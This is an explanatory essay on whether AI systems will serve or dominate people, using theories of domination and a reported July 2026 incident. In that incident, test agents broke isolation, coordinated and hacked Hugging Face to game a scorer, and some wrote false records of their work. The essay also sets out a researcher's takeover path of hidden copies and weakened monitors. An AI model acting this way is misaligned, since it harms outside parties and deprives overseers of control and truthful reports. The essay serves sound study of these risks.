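# Will AI and robots serve humanity or dominate it, and what social agreement could prevent domination?

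## What does it mean for a machine to serve people or to dominate them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that once required human thought. Researchers, governments and the public disagree about whether people will keep control of AI systems, and the robots they steer, as the technology becomes more capable, or will come to be ruled by it. They also disagree about what shared rules could prevent that. Part of the disagreement is about what "serve" and "dominate" mean. Both words come from relations between people in the household and the state, and their meaning is less clear when one party is a machine.

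### A short history of the dispute

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle described a slave as a living possession and then imagined tools that worked by themselves. If shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre on their own, he wrote, craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves. He used this example to explain why households kept slaves, and later argued that some people are slaves by nature.

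In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, argued that people were creating their own successors and would end up serving them. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, he wrote that humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. People would probably live better for it, since the machines would need human hands to feed and repair them and so would treat them kindly. With mock solemnity, Butler proposed destroying every machine at once. He added that anyone who called this impossible was only proving that the servitude had already begun.

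The word "robot" comes from the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which took it from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, artificial workers sold all over the world revolt and kill nearly everyone. The American author Isaac Asimov disliked such plots and gave his fictional robots three built-in laws, first set out in full in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Many of his stories are about how the laws go wrong. In one from 1950, the machines that manage the world economy extend the ban on harm to humanity as a whole and quietly steer people for their own good.

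Scientists took up the question in earnest after the Second World War. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing (1951) argued that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, because thinking machines would not die and could sharpen each other's wits. He referred his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, worried more about machines that obey instructions literally. The paper describes a machine that plays a war game by rules that do not match what the country wants. Such a machine could win on points while losing everything the country cares about, including the country's survival. Ten years later, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that with luck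 the computers might keep us as pets.

These are quite different futures. Butler and Minsky describe a comfortable captivity, while in Čapek almost everyone dies. Wiener's machine does exactly what somebody told it to do and does not aim to control anyone.

### The machines in question

A robot is a physical machine that senses and acts on its surroundings. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools or a robot body, so a program that only answers questions is not an agent. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all fields. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people want from it. Wiener's war-game machine illustrates the problem that alignment tries to solve.

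AI systems already drive cars, trade stocks and operate military drones, at least in prototype, according to the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. By late 2026, AI agents could also work through software projects that would take a skilled programmer many hours, and find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers. People still set the goals for most of this work.

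### Power that nobody has to use

The most developed account of domination comes from political philosophy, and in particular from Philip Pettit of Princeton University, who revived a Roman way of thinking about freedom. *Dominatio* was the Roman word for what a master had over a slave. Pettit's definition, which *Does a Mugger Dominate?* treats as the seminal one, has three parts. One party dominates another to the extent that

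1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other,
2. its use of that capacity would be arbitrary, and
3. the interference would bear on choices otherwise open to the other party.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts four kinds of interference with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Deception therefore counts as well as force. Domination requires only the capacity to interfere. An employer who could sack a worker for speaking out at election time, but lets her speak, still dominates her in that choice because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

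Arbitrary power here means uncontrolled power. Such power can be predictable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that a slave who learns to predict his master's moods gains no freedom by it. Power can also be discretionary without being arbitrary. A central bank has discretion over interest rates, but it is accountable for how it uses that discretion. Philosophers disagree about who or what must control power to keep it from being arbitrary. Frank Lovett holds that effective rules known to everyone concerned are enough. Pettit holds that the people affected must themselves have control, directly or indirectly. He gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it on less than a day's notice. The friend then restricts what she can do, but on her terms, so he does not dominate her.

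The two tests often give the same result for human rulers, since rulers who answer to nobody seldom keep to their own rules for long. They can give different results for machines, because software may apply a published rule more consistently than any official could. If a machine government followed its rules perfectly but gave its subjects no say in them, it might dominate nobody by Lovett's test but would dominate all of them by Pettit's. Pettit's test better fits Butler and Minsky's fear of losing control, which a promise of consistency does little to address. Power is arbitrary, in the sense that matters here, when the person affected does not control it.

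The rival view defines freedom as non-interference, so people are free to the extent that others leave their choices alone. Its best-known defender, Isaiah Berlin, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, replies that open doors are worth little if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes.

The two views disagree about whether a kind master's slaves are free. Suppose a master has a legal right to whip his slaves but never does, and lets them spend their days as they please. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves are largely free. They are freer than a cruel master's slaves, and a slave can become freer by getting better at flattering his owner. Most people find that hard to accept. On Pettit's account, the slaves of both masters are unfree because they have no control over the man who owns them. Thomas Simpson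 (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, points out how demanding this standard is. The powerful party's good will and sincere moral conviction are not enough, because the check has to come from outside. This reasoning leads easily to Robert Sparrow's view that even a friendly superintelligence would be a master.

Non-domination and secure non-interference call for different remedies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is a reply to critics who have long suspected that the two ideals are the same, since a slave whose master is reliably kind, and will stay so, seems to have nothing more to want. Someone who cares only about interference can try to make the master a better person, but someone who cares about domination has to reduce the master's power or the slave's dependence on him. The same choice arises with AI. Alignment improves the system's character,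 so to speak, while laws, appeals and off-switches limit what it can do to people whatever its character. A society can pursue both, but alignment alone would leave the system's power over people in place.

Simpson raises a harder objection with the case of three masters, none strong enough to coerce a slave alone, though any two could do it together. All three are benevolent and have no wish to combine. The slave still does as he likes only because they choose not to join forces, so by Pettit's reasoning he is unfree. But everyone is in that position with their neighbours. Simpson concludes that freedom from domination is impossible for anyone who lives in society, and that people must rely to some degree on one another's virtue.

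The argument seriously weakens the idea that a person could be wholly free of domination, but it is a weaker objection to measuring how free of domination people are. Pettit treats domination of a choice as a matter of degree that increases as interference becomes easier and less risky for the party able to interfere. Neighbours who would have to conspire and then face the police dominate far less than a slaveholder with a whip and a legal title. His practical test for adequate protection is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Simpson's point about virtue still holds, because a legal check on a company or a machine protects nobody unless some people are willing to use it.

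### Can a machine be a master?

Domination in Pettit's sense is a relation between agents, so it is fair to ask whether software qualifies as one. The dominated party may be unaware of the situation, but Pettit requires the dominating party to know of its power, because an agent that does not know it can interfere is not, strictly, able to. A thermostat does not meet this condition because it has no such knowledge.

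Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms cannot dominate people because they have no wills, and that they might reduce domination by replacing the discretion of moody or prejudiced officials. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, for example, customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm may simply pass on the will of the people who made it.

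That condition settles many present-day cases. If the software has no aims of its own, any master would be among the people who built, own or run it. AI agents are harder to classify. A system that pursues goals over many steps, keeps track of what it can do and chooses among plans has at least some of what Pettit requires, whether or not it is conscious. How much of this a system needs before it counts as a dominating agent is an open question. The answer matters more for assigning blame than for the people subject to the system, who lack control either way.

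### Three ways to lose power

Domination is only part of what people fear from AI. Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, each tied to a different sense of "power".

Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over people, where power over someone is roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. He specifies illegitimate power because a good basketball coach also has a great deal of power over a team, but has it with the team's consent and for its benefit, and does not disempower it. "Illegitimate" is a looser word than Pettit's "arbitrary", and Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate. Pettit's word is easier to apply here, since one can find out whether a claimant has a working right of appeal without first settling what justice requires. Bales thinks it fairly clear that capable and numerous AI systems would be able to dominate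 people if they ran crucial military and economic systems and used that position to gain wealth and political power. His doubts are about whether they would use that ability.

Incapacitation is the loss of the food, shelter, relationships and worthwhile activities that people need to build a good life. AI systems that took up most of the land and energy would incapacitate people without giving anyone orders. Domination can also occur without incapacitation, since a wealthy AI system might direct human labour by paying well for it.

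Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales imagines people living well and keeping control of most of the Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide everything that happens there. Those people would have no say in most of what civilisation became. Conversely, if a dictator ruled the world through obedient robots, nearly every living person would be dominated, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human being would still be shaping civilisation.

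All three differ from extinction. Extinction would almost certainly end human influence, and Bales notes that disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely, because many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity survives. But humans could lose their influence and live on for a very long time, as Butler's horses and dogs do.

All three also differ from ordinary dependence on technology. Most city dwellers would go hungry within weeks if refrigeration and road transport failed, but this alone does not give them a master. On Pettit's account, natural and accidental obstacles can take away a person's capacity to choose, but only another agent's control makes the person unfree. He adds that disadvantages such as poverty and illness make people vulnerable to those who would control them. Dependence on a machine does the same by making it harder to refuse whoever controls the machine.

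### Four cases

A driver asks a navigation app for the quickest way across town and follows the advice or ignores it. The app's maker could interfere by misrepresenting an option, for instance by hiding a faster road to send traffic past a restaurant that pays for the extra customers. This gives the maker a little power over the choice, but the driver can easily escape it by reading road signs or opening a rival app, so the app serves the driver. A courier might use the same app but have an employer who docks her pay whenever she leaves the suggested route. The employer has replaced her option of going another way with a costlier one, and can do so at will.

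Domination can occur when a welfare agency's automated system stops a man's payments and the agency will not hear an appeal. Jonne Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that AI systems in benefits, healthcare, finance and the courts hold arbitrary power over people's basic liberties, meaning the choices a person needs to function in a society. One common proposal is to require explanations of these systems' decisions. Maas accepts that accountability needs explanation but denies that explanation is enough. She gives the example of a dictator who explains in detail when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They would understand him better but be no more able to stop him. Inviting the public to help design the system fails for a similar reason, unless the law gives citizens a way to force the developers to listen.

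The man lacks contestation, the ability of those affected to challenge a decision and have it changed. Even if the system judged every claim correctly, claimants would still have no way to challenge it. A human clerk whose decisions were final would dominate claimants just as surely, so automation itself is not to blame. The agency holds the arbitrary power, and the machine serves the agency well. If the payments covered the man's food and rent, he may also suffer incapacitation. Humanity's influence over civilisation is unaffected.

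The maker of a household robot can resemble the kind master. Suppose the robot cooks, cleans and obeys its owner, but its maker can take command of it at any time through a remote link and has never done so. If freedom is non-interference, the family has nothing to object to until the maker uses the link. On Pettit's view, the maker already dominates the household because it could lock a door or withhold a meal at its own discretion, even if the family doesn't know about the link. But if an engineer left the link in by accident and nobody at the company knew about it, then by Pettit's awareness condition the company would not dominate anyone until somebody found out.

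A burglar who took over the robot's controls for one evening would raise the question in the title of *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, whether such brief power counts as domination. Counting every passing opportunity to interfere would make the concept far too broad to pick out a social relation such as slavery, but counting only actual attacks would erase the difference between domination and interference. It is sensible to draw the line at lasting advantage. The burglar's power ends that evening, whereas the maker's comes with the product and lasts as long as the robot does. A switch that let the owner cut the maker's link to the robot would reduce that power a good deal, and so would a law that punished unauthorised commands, provided someone could detect them.

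The power grid is the hardest of the four. An AI system balances supply and demand for a whole country, the engineers who used to do the job have retired, and nobody else could now run the grid. So far this is only extreme dependence. If an elected government sets the system's aims, independent engineers inspect it, and a replacement could be ready within a year, the public has real control over the system, even though it could not do without it tomorrow.

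Without those conditions, the government's legal right to switch the system off is of very little use, because using it would cut power to the hospitals and the water pumps. Butler's retort about the impossibility of destroying the machines applies almost word for word. Who the master is depends on further facts. It might be the company that owns the system, if the company can threaten to cut off a city, or the system itself, if it is an AI agent that pursues aims of its own and can withhold power to advance them. There may also be no master, if the system has no aims and only does its one job but cannot be replaced. People would then have lost their say over a large part of national life, though no one would have gained control of them. This local form of disenfranchisement would leave them badly exposed to whoever later learned to direct the system.

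Those possible endings correspond to three ways Bales says people could be dominated on a large scale. In a takeover, AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step, without anyone seizing power, as AI replaces them in more and more roles and the world becomes too complex for them to steer. Or a small group of people could use AI systems and robots to seize power over everyone else.

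## Could AI systems take power against people's wishes?

The argument that AI systems could take over does not assume that machines hate people or long to rule them. It starts from what a capable system would find useful in pursuing almost any goal. Bales sets out a version that draws on earlier work by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith. It comes down to five premises:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals over long periods.
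2. Power helps with most goals, so these systems will tend to seek it.
3. Their goals may differ from what people want.
4. They could gain enough power to prevail over people.
5. People would fail to stop them in time.

Critics dispute each premise. An incident in July 2026 is relevant to all five, and one of its investigators considers it far more severe than any earlier case on public record.

### The Hugging Face incident

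OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. Without any person telling them to, some of the agents got around these restrictions, found one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

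OpenAI published its findings in August in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and summarised them in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

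OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

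Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task without exploiting the weakness. They carried on because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They spent days trying to get past this check, and attacked another company in the attempt, but OpenAI's scorer had no such check.

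METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Its researchers used AI tools to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools could assign more than one reason to each agent. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), had instead described agents looking for answers to their test.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
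|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the period they could examine. Still, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and these figures show no sign that they wanted to rule people.

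### Goals, and the power to reach them

Bales gives two reasons to expect AI systems that choose actions to serve a goal. People may build them on purpose, because a machine that can be given a goal is useful, or training may produce them unintentionally. Some philosophers, following John Haugeland, object that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", and that this requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales replies that future systems might meet that condition, and that a weaker kind of goal may be enough to cause trouble.

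The July agents' behavior supports his second reply. The agent that started the message board passed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that second agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The project could therefore continue after any one agent's run ended. The effect on Hugging Face did not depend on whether any of the agents cared about the project.

It is less clear how broad such goals would be. Bales contrasts a trading system that has one minute to advise on a single trade with one that tries to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means. Only the second has much reason to seek control of civilisation, and he considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop goals that broad. The July agents had narrow goals, but OpenAI found that they rarely gave up and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. A narrow goal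 is reassuring because the system can finish and stop, but an agent with an impossible task never reaches that point.

The second premise is often called instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a simple example in Scientific American's 2016 article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Money and computing power are also useful, whatever the final goal.

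METR found something close to this. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and joined in the hope of finding something useful. The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so that others could learn from the results, and one reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero. Agents with a survival instinct would be expected to avoid such experiments, but Russell's argument doesn't assume that instinct. He argues that a machine protects itself only while doing so serves its goal.

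Bales's own objection is that the argument uses "power" in two senses. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, and a system can gain that without taking anything from anyone. A scientist who cures cancer may grow rich while her patients become more capable too. So AI systems gaining power doesn't imply that people lose it. Bales finds two better arguments for that conclusion. Controlling people can be useful, either for their labour or to stop them from switching the system off. And a system that acquires resources may deprive others of them. The July attack is a small example of the second, because the agents used Hugging Face's servers for their own purposes without trying to direct anybody.

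### Learning the wrong goal

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding results rather than writing in goals line by line. A system may therefore learn to collect the reward in ways its developers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that one kind of elaborate cheating, which included searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the system's tools, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had then reinforced it.

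The agents also picked up goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had asked it to attack that company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

Many agents wrote that the attack fell outside their task, so ignorance of the rules does not explain much of this. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account because that would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which had done so.

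This is good evidence that the agents' aims differed from their operators' wishes, but much weaker evidence of any settled aim that would show up elsewhere. Bales lists several reasons why the gap between human and machine goals might stay small enough to tolerate. For example, developers' imperfect control might still secure a minimum of respect for people, or training might instil firm limits on the means a system will use. Recent progress with language models may also make it easier to give a system decent goals.

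After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks, then ran the same test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This is evidence against a fixed drive to seize control, which should not depend so heavily on the setting. But it doesn't rule one out, because these models reason about how people test them and might act better where they expect scrutiny. A hundredfold reduction can also still leave a lot of misconduct. If the rate fell from one agent in ten under test conditions to one in a thousand under ordinary ones, 50 out of 50,000 agents would still break the rules.

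METR itself thinks more work is needed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would examine which training runs produced the conduct and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The August investigation did not cover either question.

### Enough power to prevail

The fourth premise depends on the AI systems' ability and numbers, and on people having already put them in charge of parts of the economy and the armed forces. According to Bales, it also depends on whether the systems could coordinate.

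In July, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together and gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers and, by 19 July, of an OpenAI research cluster. They divided up the work, set rules for when to wait and when to proceed, and began signing messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity. METR judged that together they achieved results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

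They were also clumsy. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and METR never saw them succeed in fooling the scorer. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Breaking into computers is also much less than governing a country. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that a breach that proves how powerful a model is can also help sell it, a pattern that the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". That is a good reason to be wary when OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but it does little to discredit the findings of METR's researchers, who took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

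In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of those researchers, gives her personal view of how a breach could lead to an AI takeover. She thinks agents could secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and draw newer models into the group. If the company kept handing work to its AI systems, the group could come to control how the company built the next ones. Governments and armies might by then depend on those systems, and the group could take power by force.

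Much of this path depends on people choosing to keep delegating. Bales adds that an attempt to use force would be risky for the AI system making it. People would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if several systems competed for power, people could ally with some against the rest. The July evidence casts doubt on such alliances. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, and two different models worked together. But both models came from one company and the agents all had the same kind of task, so systems built by rivals for opposed purposes might not help one another so readily.

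### Stopping them in time

OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent in training left the first note for other agents. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the repairs wiped the message board, though the leaders in charge had not realized it existed. Testing resumed and the agents rebuilt the board by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July, about ten weeks after the first note and four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

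The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, ran exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, monitoring and response lagged well behind what existing and upcoming models could do.

The best reply is that OpenAI already had better defences but had not applied them. It used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On this reading, people failed in an ordinary way that they know how to fix, and they did eventually stop the agents.

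That is persuasive about July, though OpenAI made its estimate knowing what to look for. It is less persuasive about later systems. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely wrote about deceiving people. Even so, about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done, though those it found were small and obvious tests. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also work only while the model writes down its real reasons. Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators, and she doubts that the next group will give such a clear warning.

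### The case for lasting service

The best-known defender of the opposite view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun thinks people will set the goals of AI systems and the systems will remain subservient. In 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Bales records.

LeCun argues that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate traits, since plenty of brilliant people have no interest in power. Humans care about rank because they descend from social animals that competed for it. Machines have no such ancestry, and engineers have no reason to give them that desire. Companies also have a commercial reason to build obedient machines, because few people will buy one that disobeys them. Russell, who is far more worried than LeCun, agrees about the commercial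 pressure. He wrote that if one household robot cooked the family cat for dinner, the whole industry would go out of business.

The July incident fits LeCun's account of motive fairly well. The agents showed no interest in ruling anyone, and most of those OpenAI launched never appeared on the message board. Yet people had set the goal, and the agents pursued it by attacking an unrelated company. LeCun may well be right that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, but that does not mean an intelligent system will obey. For the takeover argument to hold, a system need only treat people's rules as obstacles. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" was too grand a term, since the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. That may be true, but the second premise predicts exactly this behavior.

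Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make an argument that depends less on AI systems' goals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because organisations change slowly. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures or technical breakthroughs. They also doubt that anyone would trust a system with important decisions before it had proved reliable in lesser ones, where dangerous behaviour would become apparent. Later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they described their thesis as the causal claim that AI does good and harm when people use it, not when developers build it, which gives companies, governments and individuals many chances to intervene.

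This is the strongest case for expecting people to stay in charge, because it holds even if a few systems have bad goals. It also fits OpenAI's remedies, such as better isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary security measures. But the July agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had put the main model to use outside the company, and they took access to Hugging Face that nobody had decided to give them. A critic, oliviahelens, suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but this doesn't address the essay's argument. Adoption could still be slow, which would leave time to learn from failures like the one in July.

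### Two earlier forecasts

In his 2016 essay, Russell predicted conflict between people and machines. Two years later, Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington responded to such fears in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. He argued that machines have no will of their own and are no more likely to turn on people than a hand is to slap its owner. He expected everyone to have a "digital double" within about a decade, an AI companion that would research cars, attend job interviews and go on millions of virtual dates for its owner.

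Events have since tested two of Domingos's assumptions. The first was that a system's goals stay the same however good it becomes at reaching them. In July, agents with separate tasks drifted into working for what some of them called a "collective", and one wrote in its reasoning that it had diverged from its original task. The second was that people can check a machine's results and verify that it has kept within its limits. OpenAI could do that in principle, but it took weeks to notice that anything was wrong, and some of the records were false. Domingos's claim that machines lack a will of their own remains untested, since nobody agrees on what would count as a will. His view that the main danger lies in the people who control AI could be right whether or not machines have one.

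Russell doubted that anyone could seal a superintelligent machine behind a firewall, because no firewall had yet kept out ordinary humans. That doubt has held up well, though it has been tested only on systems that fall short of superintelligence. He also thought people probably had decades to prepare. This could still prove right, since superintelligence has not arrived, but it looks less safe to assume than it did in 2016.

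His proposed solution has been tested less. He argued that a machine should aim only to realise human values, but should be uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because it would infer from their reaching for the switch that it was about to do something they did not want. The July agents were instead uncertain about what the scorer would accept, and they went to great lengths to find out, but hardly ever asked what a person would accept.

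### How much power radical disempowerment would take

Even if AI systems gained a good deal of power, the worst outcomes would not automatically follow. Bales argues that a system would have both the ability and the motive to control people only if its abilities fell within a certain range. A weaker system could not control them, and a far stronger one would have no reason to, because it would have little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their resistance. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone and is unsure whether it exists.

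A system inside that zone might still prefer trade to force. War is expensive even for the winner, and countries often buy what they want from one another. An AI system could likewise hire people instead of coercing them. It could also protect itself by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now.

An extremely powerful system could still incapacitate people by taking the resources they need, but it would have reason to do so only if its goals were so broad that no amount of resources would fulfil them. The most radical disempowerment therefore requires systems that are far more capable than people and pursue very broad goals without limit. Bales accepts that the case for expecting disempowerment is relatively strong if these conditions hold. He finds the existing arguments for it speculative and considers the matter unsettled, though he leans towards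 scepticism.

The July incident is fresh evidence that developers do not fully control their systems' goals and that AI agents will cooperate without being asked to. It provides little evidence about whether a system would ever seek unlimited resources. But it does illustrate a possibility that Bales mentions and sets aside, that many systems with narrow goals might together act like a single system with a broad one. Each July agent's goal was to pass one test, but once the agents pooled their efforts, they sought access and tools that would be useful for almost anything.

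### What the experts estimate

Expert opinion on an AI takeover ranges from ridicule, in LeCun's case, to alarm. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both take the threat seriously. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

Cotra's assessment is among the most alarming from anyone who has studied the transcripts. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way to a full takeover. She is describing how far AI conduct has moved on several scales, including the number of agents cooperating, the ambition of their projects and their willingness to deceive. Her figure is not the probability of a takeover, so someone could accept it and still think a takeover unlikely, because they believe the remaining distance is much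 harder to cover or that people will now take more care.

She separately expects that within six months of August 2026, the most advanced agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This forecast does not cover whether they would try it or get away with it. She calls a full takeover from there plausible but gives no odds.

The experts are often answering different questions. LeCun was talking about a threat to humanity's existence, Bales was guessing what AI systems will want, and Cotra was forecasting what they will be able to do. LeCun and Cotra could both be right if agents became able to hide inside a company by early 2027 but never had a reason to use that ability against people.

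## Would a well-meaning superintelligence still be a master?

Suppose alignment succeeds, and a superintelligence that could control people has no wish to harm them. AI researchers often call such a system friendly, and many of them regard building one as the goal. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it would still be a disaster, because people would be free only for as long as the machine chose to leave them alone. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disputes that conclusion. His reconstruction of Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

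1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate people, because it could interfere in their choices without their control.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people reject the first premise outright. The second follows from Pettit's account of freedom, so anyone who thinks freedom is only non-interference can reject it. Sparrow spends most of his effort on the third.

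Luck uses a flight to explain why the best case matters. Most people board planes despite the small risk of a fatal crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible result were a hijacking that ended safely after several terrible days, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds. People who see life under a friendly superintelligence as the safe arrival still have to weigh it against the risks. If Sparrow is right that it resembles the hijacking, people can reject it without weighing the risks, provided that life without superintelligence is no worse.

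### The pets of kind owners

Minsky hoped the machines might keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, welcomed the idea in 2015, saying people would want to be the family pet and be looked after. Sparrow replies that a pet is still a pet even if its owner is kind. A dog may be free to roam the house, but its owner can end that freedom any day, and the dog has no way to stop him.

Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye. They pass if nobody's power gives them good reason for fear or deference, regardless of how they feel. So someone can be free but too timid to meet anyone's gaze, and a slave is still a slave even if he stares defiantly at his master.

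Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have reason to please it, as cats and dogs please whoever feeds them, and they would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. But he moves quickly from the machine's superior intelligence to its superior power. People can pass Pettit's test despite large differences in wealth and influence, and presumably in talent, so long as nobody can interfere with others at will. They might therefore pass it with a brilliant system that could do nothing without permission. Sparrow's argument also needs the assumption, common in writing about superintelligence, that such a machine could escape any limits people set.

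Niko Kolodny, a critic of Pettit, thinks people object mainly to being inferior to other people. He holds that only natural persons can make someone inferior, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. If so, it is hard to see how a machine could be anyone's superior, however powerful it became. Pettit answers that a slave's main complaint is his exposure to the master's power, and that his low rank is secondary. The comparison with pets supports Pettit, because an animal whose owner can have it put down is in danger whether or not anyone ranks it below the owner.

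### Three ways to make the machine safe for freedom

Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, so a friendly machine could dominate people even though it would presumably interfere only for their good. Pettit also counts it as domination when someone overrides your view of your own interests with theirs, even for your sake. Knowing more than someone does not by itself give you the right to decide for them. A doctor usually knows more medicine than her patient, for example, but still needs his consent. The philosopher David Estlund calls the belief that expertise confers authority the expert/boss fallacy, as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

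Pettit separates two concerns about a powerful party. One is that it might interfere with people, and this concern shrinks as interference becomes less likely. The other is that people are under its power at all, which remains true however unlikely interference is. A machine's proven goodwill could therefore remove almost all of the first concern without reducing the second. The distinction doesn't settle how much people should sacrifice to avoid being under a machine's power. Someone could accept it and still think a cure for most diseases well worth living under that power.

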